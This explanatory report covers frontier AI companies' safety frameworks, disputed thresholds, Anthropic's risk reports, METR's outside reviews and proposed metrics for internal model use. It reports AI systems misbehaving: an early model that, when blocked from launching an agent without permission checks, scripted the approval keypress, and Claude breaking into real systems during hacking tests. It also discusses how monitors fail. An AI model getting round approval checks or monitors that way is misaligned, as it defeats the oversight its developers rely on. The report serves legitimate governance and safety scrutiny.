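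Several outside readers saw no ambiguity. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be calling the criteria ambiguous "rather than admit they didn't follow their plan". Gallagher reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, and the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz also found the wording unambiguous. The Midas Project also argues that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. This is a fair point, because OpenAI put its clarification in the safety report for the model that needed it. A dated internal document showing that staff already read the rule this way in 2025 would do much to clear the company. Without one, OpenAI appears to have adopted this reading just for this release.

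Even if OpenAI's reading is right, its defence depends on the model lacking an ability that OpenAI has no definitive way to measure. OpenAI says the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy, which is weaker than saying the model lacks it. The Midas Project points out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. To judge the finding, an outsider would need the list of indirect tests, the pass marks OpenAI set beforehand, the scores, and any dissent within the Safety Advisory Group. The break-in at Hugging Face five months later can't settle the matter, because different models carried it out.

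A court might have to decide what the rule means, since SB 53 binds OpenAI to its own framework. The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. California's lawsuit of November 2026 relies on older laws, so it may leave this question open. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework, and a company has a strong incentive to argue that unclear cases are not violations.

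### Google and the question of which model it had tested

Google's Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer reasoning before it answers. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

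The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations for Deep Think. A spokesperson answered that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro. After a follow-up question, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations and had found the model "safe to launch". The following week, the company brought out Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a separate model card for it. The Midas Project infers from this that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, and that the public had used an unannounced model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

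The timing is suggestive but not proof. Comparing the two benchmark scores exaggerates the change to the underlying model, because only one comes from a mode that reasons for longer. The extra reasoning time could account for much of the jump.

Google's commitment concerns performance, and a rise in score from 31.1% to 84.6% is plainly a change in performance, even if the underlying model is the same. If extra reasoning makes a model much better at puzzles, it may also make it better at planning a cyberattack. Google's second answer is the better defence, because if the company did run additional tests, it may have kept its promise to evaluate and failed only to publish the results.

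This is the easiest of the four disputes to resolve, because Google could name the exact model version that Deep Think was running on 12 February and give the date and results of the additional evaluations. If the Midas Project is right about which version users had that week, Google's transparency report under SB 53 was arguably due on 12 February.

### Anthropic's two documents and the end of its pause commitment

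Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) dates from September 2023 and consisted of "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a certain dangerous ability, Anthropic would put specified safeguards in place or pause. In notes on its plans from October 2024, Anthropic wrote that reaching certain thresholds "requires us to upgrade our safeguards". The prospect of a pause was part of the policy's appeal. *RSPs are pauses done right*, by a researcher at the company, recommended such policies as a concrete alternative to vaguer calls to halt AI development.

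Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but instead of using the RSP to comply with the law, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before the law took effect. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The law could therefore enforce the framework, which left most decisions to Anthropic's discretion, but not the detailed commitments in the voluntary RSP.

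On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which dropped the commitment to pause if it could not meet its own safety requirements. Critics say that Anthropic broke its word, and that it had kept the commitment from being legally enforceable while it was in effect.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, defends it by arguing that the old framework put Anthropic under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models did not have the dangerous abilities in question. For example, if tests of a model's ability to help make a biological weapon give mixed results, declaring the ability present means the company must delay the model, perhaps for months, while its rivals keep selling theirs. The company loses nothing for now by declaring the ability absent. The people who decide work for the company and know these consequences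 in advance.

Karnofsky says that Anthropic did not make unreasonable calls under this pressure. Even if each decision was reasonable, there may still be a problem if every borderline result was decided in the company's favour, and looking at any single decision would not reveal it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that an incentive not to declare thresholds reached could give the public a misleading picture of the risk. This matters for disclosure as well as for safety, because outsiders rely on the published finding of "not present". OpenAI had the same incentive when it judged the autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex.

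The argument accounts for the strain on the rule, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had to remove the pause. The company could have kept it and let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Without the pause, the company has less reason to avoid an honest finding, but the finding also matters less.

Anthropic's other justification is competition. GovAI summarises it as a collective action problem, in which the danger depends on what all frontier developers do, so a company that slows down alone leaves the lead to less careful ones. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". AI policy writers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing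 power would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns.

It is unclear whether the pause was ever a promise. Anthropic (2026) calls the RSP voluntary, and Anthropic writes in version 3.0 that it always intended the policy to be "a living document". Version 3.1 followed five weeks later, on 2 April. In his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky describes goals that never depended on ironclad commitments. He hoped that common practice among companies would set a minimum for regulation if political will was strong, and be the best available protection if it was weak.

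One commenter on the same post remembered it differently, writing that Anthropic employees had almost always described the RSP as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. The commenter made an exception for Karnofsky, who they said had been clear and consistent. Another commenter disputed the exception, pointing out that Karnofsky had written a report called *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments, which limits what he can say about what the company meant by them.

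Documents from 2023 and 2024, such as recruitment material and briefings for policymakers, would show how firmly Anthropic presented the pause to people who relied on it. An outsider would have to regrade the old test results, without knowing what Anthropic had concluded, to find out whether the pressure distorted any decision. Anthropic's risk reports may supply some of that evidence for newer models. The claim that pausing alone would make the world less safe is much harder to test, because it depends on what rivals would have done.

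### Four ways around a threshold

Gallagher sorts the companies by whether they evaded, ignored or changed their rules. Sorting the cases by mechanism is more useful for designing disclosures, because detecting each mechanism requires different information.

| Mechanism | Main case | Similar case | What a company could publish to expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the number | xAI: 49% against a limit of 50% | None among these companies | All test runs, with the prompt used and the margin of error |
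| Reading the rule narrowly | OpenAI: safeguards needed only with long-range autonomy | xAI: limit not applied to a coding model | Interpretations and exceptions, dated before release |
| Choosing the unit measured | Google: tests of Gemini 3 Pro applied to the new Deep Think | xAI: Grok 4 Fast passed with reasoning and failed without it | The exact version and mode that each test covered |
| Rewriting the rule | Anthropic: version 3.0 without the pause | xAI: no numerical limit from June 2026 | Old and new wording side by side, and whether current models would have met the old rule |

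xAI appears in every row, partly because it published a precise number that outsiders could check against its model cards. A company with a vague framework would appear in none of them. Meeting the number, the usual form of Goodhart's law, is also the least well supported of the four. In the other cases the companies left the score alone and disputed or changed what it applied to.

Rewriting a rule openly is more honest than stretching it because readers can see the change, but it is also what the law restrains least. SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes and justifies the change, and Anthropic had written a separate document, not its RSP, to comply with the law. The law's ban on misleading claims might still cover false statements about following a voluntary policy.

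Anthropic kept its firmest commitments out of the document that California could enforce. xAI included its 50% limit in its enforceable framework but removed it six months later. Both enforceable documents ended up without these precise commitments, which is worrying. xAI's motive is uncertain, since its June framework also borrows heavily from the structure and terms of the EU Code of Practice, and the company may have had doubts about the benchmark. Still, a company has a reason not to publish a number if it can be punished for missing it, and the pattern fits Lyon and Maxwell's prediction that penalties lead some companies to disclose less.

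### Who should write the standards

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has argued that the freedom SB 53 leaves to companies may be a strength. In this view, the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and technologists should lead. The MASK limit supports this view. If California had written "below 50% on MASK" into law in 2025, developers would now be legally bound to a test that critics consider nearly irrelevant to catastrophe and that miscounts role-play as lying. Companies also know their systems best, and some will publish a demanding policy only if they can revise it later.

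Gallagher accepts that policymakers shouldn't write the technical standards, but objects to letting the regulated companies write them. Adler has said that companies should not be allowed to grade their own homework. An audit alone wouldn't resolve Gallagher's objection, because the companies would still be setting the standards. Anthropic, for example, would probably pass an audit against its Frontier Compliance Framework because the document requires so little.

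*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* supports the complaint about weak content. In it, researchers at SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing important steps, including pausing development. Several measured risk relative to competitors, which would let standards fall across the whole industry. Some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. The researchers warn that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat unless the company publishes a log of changes with reasons.

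The researchers acknowledge that the low scores don't necessarily mean bad faith, because AI risk management is young and they compared it with industries that have had decades of practice. They also found that a company that adopted the best existing practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. That gap is harder to excuse, because the speed of technical change can't explain why companies leave out measures that a competitor has already written down. The gap was widest on governance, where the methods are the most familiar from other industries.

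Gallagher proposes accounting as a model. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private non-profit body, writes the rules for company accounts under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a version for AI in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and licensed private bodies compete to develop technical methods for achieving them. No such institution exists yet. If developers could choose the most lenient body, competition could recreate the original problem, so the government would have to supervise these bodies closely.

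Ball's argument is strongest for the thresholds themselves, which depend on new research, and much weaker for how companies report against them. An outside body could now require companies to name the exact version tested, date every exception before release, and keep running the old test alongside a new one. These rules would not become outdated with the next model, and companies could still choose their own thresholds.

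## Anthropic's risk reports and what outside reviewers could see

When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, it promised to publish Risk Reports at least twice a year, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and how well its safeguards work. The public versions leave out passages that the company considers sensitive. METR, an outside group, has read fuller versions and published its own verdicts, so outsiders can learn something about what the missing passages contain. Anthropic also runs a Transparency Hub, a website with counts of banned accounts, appeals and legal requests.

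### Banned accounts and switched-off filters

The enforcement figures that earned Anthropic a point in the Stanford index, such as its 690,000 banned accounts, are easy to produce because each ban leaves a record. They are useful to a customer who wonders how often Anthropic bans people by mistake. They are a poor measure of severe risk, because an account banned for spam counts as much as one banned for seeking help with a pathogen. The total also rises whether misuse increases or Anthropic gets better at catching it. The number of legal requests depends mostly on police forces and courts.

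The August 2026 Risk Report contains a figure that bears more directly on severe risk. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to block help with biological weapons. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company disclosed these classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, or about 400,000 a day. Ban figures could not have revealed the gap, because classifiers catch nobody while they are off, which if anything lowers the number of bans.

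The figure of 133 million exchanges is hard to interpret on its own. Most of them probably had nothing to do with biology, and Anthropic presumably knew who its contractors were. To judge the risk, a reader would want to know how many people were involved and whether anyone had searched the stored conversations for dangerous requests. But the figure shows that a company can measure some of the things that bear on severe risk.

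Counts are not a useful measure of other lapses. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists several from the August report. In one, AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. In another, Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production training run. Each would count as a single incident next to hundreds of thousands of bans, so readers need a description of what happened.

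### What Anthropic has promised to report

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy sets the rules for its Risk Reports. Under version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, including every publicly released model and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. Anthropic always counts an internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research as one of these higher-risk models.

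If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of reaching that conclusion.

In each report, Anthropic must describe the threats it considered, its test results, the safeguards in place and how effective they are. It must also estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report. The board normally sees it only afterwards. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals being just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report.

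For governance metrics, the policy's most valuable requirement is that Anthropic review its previous report. It must disclose "noteworthy" cases in which its safeguards differed from its description, even temporarily, and any safety goals it missed. Unlike California law, the policy would require Anthropic to disclose a two-week gap in its monitoring, provided it considered the gap noteworthy. The contractor gap is the kind of fact this rule should reveal. In August, Anthropic also downgraded a verdict it had published in February.

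Disclosure of a safeguard's operating status can come late. The August report covered models as of 15 July. If a safeguard had failed on 16 July, Anthropic could have waited about seven months to disclose it, in the next report, due by February 2027.

### Breaches of the policy itself

Anthropic has not firmly committed to publishing its own non-compliance. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and can choose among several recipients in case the complaint concerns the officer in charge. The board gets a quarterly update on these reports, including unconfirmed ones. If the company confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board, and it "may provide public notice". Anthropic already prepares the quarterly update, so it could publish the number of reports and the number confirmed with almost no extra work.

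Anthropic has sometimes volunteered such information. In October 2024 it listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the first version of the policy. These included finishing one round of tests three days late and running some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. In three of the four cases it responded at least partly by changing or clarifying the policy, and it doubled the interval between tests from three months to six. It gave the reasonable explanation that tight deadlines lead to rushed, lower-quality testing. But these breaches were small and easy to admit, so they are weak evidence of how the company would handle a serious one.

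About once a year Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The policy does not commit the company to publishing the result, whereas Illinois will require a published audit, with redactions, from 2028. Because the reviewers check only procedure, they could confirm that a Risk Report came out on time and went to the right people without assessing whether its conclusion was correct. An external reviewer such as METR is supposed to assess the conclusion. GovAI considers the Risk Reports a valuable addition but notes that they still rely largely on what the company reports about itself.

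### When an outsider has to see the full report

Anthropic can redact a Risk Report to comply with the law, to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, or for other, unspecified reasons. It must disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief justification. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report. They can object if they think the public version is misleading, though they also have an interest in the company's success.

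An external review is compulsory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is so heavily redacted that readers could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. One way to cross it is for AI progress to run at double its earlier rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. Anthropic has the same incentive as under the old policy to find that a threshold has not been reached. The company's leaders, the board or the Trust decide whether the redactions are heavy enough to require a review. The Trust can also request a review at any time, which is a useful safeguard if it has enough information to know when to ask.

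The written terms of a compulsory review are strong. Within a week of the report going to the board and the Trust, reviewers get all of it except what the law prevents Anthropic from sharing. Anthropic asks them to publish comments within 30 days, and they may criticise the company freely as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

Anthropic has voluntarily let METR review its risk reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see exactly what the public version would leave out. A few months later, METR (2026) reviewed another report, on the model Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewers saw five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

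### METR's October review

The table of contents of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists eight main claims about misalignment. They include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that harm from the misalignment Anthropic knows about should be low, and that its safeguards would probably stop most of the rest. The company concluded from the eight claims that the risk of catastrophic harm was low.

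Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. The reviewers made minor edits after Anthropic commented but changed none of their conclusions.

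METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put much less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. The argument from limited ability weakens as new models become more capable. Anthropic writes in its policy that a case for safety may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations" and will later need evidence from monitoring, restrictions and the model's own behaviour. METR's review suggests that this later evidence is not ready.

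Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. The second criticism is more serious because it affects how much a reader should learn from a verdict of "low". As an illustration, suppose a reader starts out thinking that high and low risk are equally likely, and that Anthropic's methods return "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low. If the methods also return "low" 80% of the time when the risk is high, the verdict should raise the reader's confidence in low risk only from 50% to 54%. If they return "low" just 20% of the time when the risk is high, confidence should rise to 83%. Anthropic could help readers most by publishing how often its methods detect problems that its staff have planted.

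METR's review came out on 20 October, more than nine weeks after the report. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, so the review covered models the company had already improved on.

### Withheld examples

Part of the review covered Anthropic's monitoring of its own models. The internal report included examples missing from the public version. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

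Anthropic's redactions could give readers a flattering picture even if nobody intended to mislead them. The best evidence that a monitor is weak is a detailed case in which it missed something, but such a case is also the most useful to an attacker, or to a misaligned model that reads about it. A description of how the monitor is supposed to work is much safer to publish. A company that removes only dangerous details will therefore tend to cut failures and keep successes, as it would if it were disclosing selectively.

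A company can correct for the bias by replacing each withheld example with a less dangerous fact, one that doesn't explain how to get past a monitor. It could publish how many failures it left out, how serious they were and how long each lasted, or the share of test cases its monitors missed.

### The missing doubt about a factor of two

METR's second review of the August report, published on 5 November, covered risks from automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). The reviewers again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

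*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's passage on the speed-up from AI. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

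The public sentence was accurate if the true figure was 1.97, but it omitted the company's uncertainty about whether the figure was above or below 2. The policy's threshold also refers to a doubling, and crossing it helps determine whether an external review is compulsory. Admitting this doubt seems unlikely to have helped a competitor. The few missing words changed what a reader would conclude, which is a reason not to measure redactions by length.

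Alongside this review, METR published a much larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details could help rival developers move faster.

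Commercial sensitivity is a stronger reason for redaction here than for most governance metrics, because METR had studied computing power, training methods and forecasts for future models, all of which a rival would like to have. But the redactions meant readers had to take the main conclusion largely on trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, inferred that the hidden evidence supported the case for acceleration more strongly than the published figures did. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the study at all. He also backed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full version.

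### Who controls the text

A company can influence a published review by withholding facts, changing the wording or blocking publication. METR has worked under several combinations of these controls. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 assessed how AI agents might act against the companies that use them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine internal models and non-public evidence for the report. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public facts could appear in the public report but had no editorial control over it, according to *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's repost of METR's announcement.

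Under these terms, a company could remove a number but could not soften a judgement or stop the report. METR could also say that a conclusion depended on something it was not allowed to show. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) makes a single statement for all four companies, that none of them redacted anything important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. Readers therefore learn what they most need to know, but not how much each company held back.

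The terms of later outside reviews were sometimes worse. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. Readers would need to see the draft to know what Anthropic changed.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | The company's power over the text | What METR disclosed about it |
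|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Internal models and non-public evidence from four companies | Approve which non-public facts appeared | Nothing else important to the conclusions was missing, except where noted |
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten business days of testing | Review and edit | Anthropic had the chance to edit; METR approved the result |
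| Misalignment review, October | The internal Risk Report | Veto or redact | No redactions, no changed conclusions, minor edits |
| Study of research speed, November | Eleven weeks of internal data and about 15 interviews | Redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence was missing |

The October review had no redactions, but its terms were the weakest of the four because Anthropic could have blocked its publication. Even if a company never uses such a veto, readers cannot tell whether a run of mild verdicts means that the company is safe or that it blocked the harsh ones.

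### What a reviewer should disclose about redactions

METR's November study comes closest to a model for disclosing redactions. The evaluators secured the right to say whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on them. They gave a rough amount ("a majority" of the key evidence), quoted the company's reason, and included a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. METR acknowledges that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing the confidential information, so even a willing reviewer can't always be specific.

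Under its policy, Anthropic asks external reviewers to describe the general scope of the redactions, say whether they accept the stated reasons, and judge whether the company struck a fair balance with the public interest. It also asks them to report whether any redaction is material to a point on which they disagree with Anthropic. This last request is too narrow, because redacted evidence can matter just as much when the reviewer agrees. If METR accepts the verdict of low risk, readers need to know whether the published evidence alone would have persuaded METR.

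The policy also omits whether the withheld material makes the company look better or worse than the public version does. This was the most useful thing the October review revealed about redaction. A reviewer can write one sentence, such as "The examples we saw made monitoring look weaker," without helping an attacker. Companies rarely have a good reason to keep this secret for safeguards, although it can be sensitive for commercial progress, since rivals would like to know that a company is moving faster than it admits.

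Reviewers should also publish the changes their work brings about. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) updates an earlier review of the February report to account for changes Anthropic was planning to make. It still concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR (2026) published the original and updated reviews together, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can tell what each side changed.

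### Payment, access and friendship

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November study, but it accepted free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models, and used them mostly to analyse data. It also receives access and tokens from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Free tokens are worth money to an organisation that runs large experiments, so a reviewer that says it was not paid should also publish their approximate value.

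METR probably depends on AI companies more for access than for tokens. It can test publicly available models without a company's help, but it can review internal reports and data only with the company's permission, and a company that dislikes one review can decline the next. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. The essay responds to a September proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way, but a bank can't remove them because it dislikes their findings.

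Gyges also objects to personal ties. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work from the same shared research centre as METR. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, or who are related to, in a romantic relationship with or living with someone who works there. It would still allow reviewers who are friends with Anthropic employees or work in the same building. In a field this small, a stricter rule might exclude most qualified reviewers, so reviewers should at least name such ties in each review, as METR did.

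METR's published verdicts are some evidence against the charge that it goes easy on Anthropic, since a reviewer mainly trying to keep its access would have been less critical. METR found the February report's argument inadequate, criticised the August report in October, and in November doubted whether Anthropic had stayed below its early-warning threshold.

METR's involvement also helped uncover a break-in without METR having to exercise any authority. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth break-in, from January, which might otherwise have gone undisclosed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company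 then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Anthropic has since expanded METR's access, announcing on 15 October that six METR staff would be able to use internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team does. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the company will have no veto over METR's risk analysis. The three researchers who wrote the October review had started under the older terms. Anthropic could still end the arrangement, so METR would need a standing right to announce that a company has withdrawn its access, and on what date.

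## Proposals for regular reporting on models used inside the company

Anthropic reports on its internal models on a schedule that it set and can change. Several groups of researchers have proposed reporting rules for all frontier developers that would also cover models used inside the company. Most of the groups favour a report about every three months, but they differ on what should trigger an extra one.

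### Six weeks inside Anthropic

Companies use their best models before anyone outside can. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026), a guide written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the gap at roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4. The gap has since shrunk, but the models now do riskier work. Employees run them as agents with access to the company's code and training systems, and some internal versions lack the safety filters included in the versions customers use.

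Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking skills, shows how a report tied to public release can miss incidents during internal use. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff began using an early version on 24 February. The company announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, when it gave a limited group of partners access for defensive security work. During internal use, Anthropic observed "a few dozen significant incidents", nearly all with earlier versions. Its monitoring also caught an early version that had tried to start a second agent with the permission checks turned off. When the system blocked this, the model started the agent with normal checks and wrote a script that pressed the approval key.

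Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky these versions were when it first used them. It disclosed this in a system card for a model it had decided not to release generally. A less open company could have said nothing, and California might have learned of the risk only from a confidential quarterly summary.

Reports at fixed intervals can miss a model that staff are using. The most capable model in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report was Claude Opus 4.6, but staff were using Mythos Preview by the end of that month.

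### Fifteen questions about internal models

Charnock and colleagues list 15 questions for developers, grouped under four headings. They count a model as internally deployed if the developer uses it for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or testing other models. Earlier papers counted only models that nobody outside the company could use. The broader definition works better for judging safeguards, because an agent that edits training code can do the same damage whether or not customers can also use it.

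| Head | What the developer would disclose | What the public could see | What regulators or trusted reviewers would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; scores on a few benchmarks; share of internal computing that goes to internal models; areas where their abilities differ from public models | Benchmark scores; relation to public models, after a short delay; computing in rough or normalised form | Detailed computing figures; relation to public models before the delay ends |
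| Usage | Kinds of task; how long models work without human steering; share of training-pipeline changes that a human expert reviews, and how | Summary of the kinds of task | Where in the pipeline models work, and with how much autonomy |
| Safety mitigations | Safeguards in place; attempts to defeat them; results of tests for misalignment and for how well people can monitor the model's reasoning | Alignment training methods; general or redacted accounts of safeguards | Details of monitoring systems and stress tests |
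| Governance | Banned uses; rules and reporting channels for staff; behaviours the company monitors and its planned responses; how it reviews its practices; who has access | Summaries of monitoring, escalation and staff policies | Which employees have access; details of audits |

Only about a third of the questions require a number, and the rest require descriptions, which are harder to compare between companies or over time.

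Charnock and colleagues accept that answering all 15 questions would be a burden, so they suggest starting with four: which behaviours a company monitors and how it would respond to them, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models, which safeguards are in place, and what share of training-pipeline changes a human expert reviews. They chose these because answering them has large benefits and takes little work. The list is realistic because companies already publish part of the answers, but only the last answer is a rate that outsiders could track.

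A company's practice may also differ from its stated rules. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies list which actions their AI systems may take and what human approval each one needs. It warns that staff may grant exceptions easily or approve requests without much thought. Reporting the number of exceptions alongside the list would help show how strictly staff apply the rules.

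For now, Charnock and colleagues let developers decide which answers to publish and which to keep confidential. A company could therefore publish strong benchmark scores and send an embarrassing review rate only to a regulator. Regulators could prevent this by specifying in advance which answers must be public.

Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report benchmark scores at each major update or every 90 days, and the report as a whole at each significant change in how they use their models or every 90 days. Without the 90-day limit, a company could avoid reporting by describing every update as minor. They suggest using RE-Bench, which compares AI agents with human experts on research engineering, and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of long programming tasks. They note that the most capable models may be approaching the top scores on both. Once a model scores 97%, a much better successor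 can gain only three points, so developers would have to add harder tests to keep the reports useful.

### Two of the figures, worked through

The first figure is the share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviewed:

*Review share = changes that a human expert reviewed ÷ all changes × 100*

Suppose a company makes 4,000 changes in one quarter and its experts review 3,000 of them, or 75%. In the next quarter, agents write much more of the code. The company makes 10,000 changes and its experts review 3,500, so the share falls to 35%. The experts review more changes than before, but the number of unreviewed changes rises from 1,000 to 6,500.

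A fall in the share of work that people review suggests that AI is producing work faster than people can check it. The fall could also have a harmless cause, such as thousands of automatic formatting changes. Chan and colleagues recommend reading such figures together. A falling review share would be much more worrying if the company was also finding more defects.

The company could raise its review share without reviewing more code by bundling changes. If it combined the 6,500 unreviewed changes into 650 bundles of ten, the total would fall to 4,150 changes and the review share would be 84%. It could also loosen its definition of a review. Chan and colleagues point out that one company might count a quick glance while another counts only a detailed audit.

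Publishing the number of changed lines and the typical time per review would make both tricks easier to spot. Chan and colleagues propose a stronger check, which is to randomly sample AI-written work and record what review each item received, what defects it had, how serious they were and when someone found them. If reviewed changes had as many defects as unreviewed ones, the reviews might be doing little good, unless the experts had chosen the riskiest changes to review. Charnock and colleagues think defect figures may belong in private summaries to regulators because the figures could expose weak oversight.

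The second figure concerns inference, the computing a company uses to run its models after training them:

*Internal-model share = inference on internally deployed models ÷ all internal inference × 100*

Charnock and colleagues would have a company report the share of its internal inference compute used by internally deployed models, averaged over the month before publication. If a company uses 2 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) for internal inference in a month, 1.2 million of them on internally deployed models, the share is 60%. Suppose that three months later those models use 3.2 million out of 4 million GPU-hours, or 80%. The rise could mean that the company's internal models have moved further ahead of its public ones, or that agents are taking over more of the research.

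Chan and colleagues would also compare internal inference with the computing that serves customers, which helps to separate automation from ordinary growth. If internal use doubled from 2 million GPU-hours a month to 4 million while customers' use doubled from 18 million to 36 million, internal use stayed at 10% of all inference because the whole company had doubled in size. If customers' use stayed at 18 million, the internal share rose from 10% to 18%, which is better evidence of automation.

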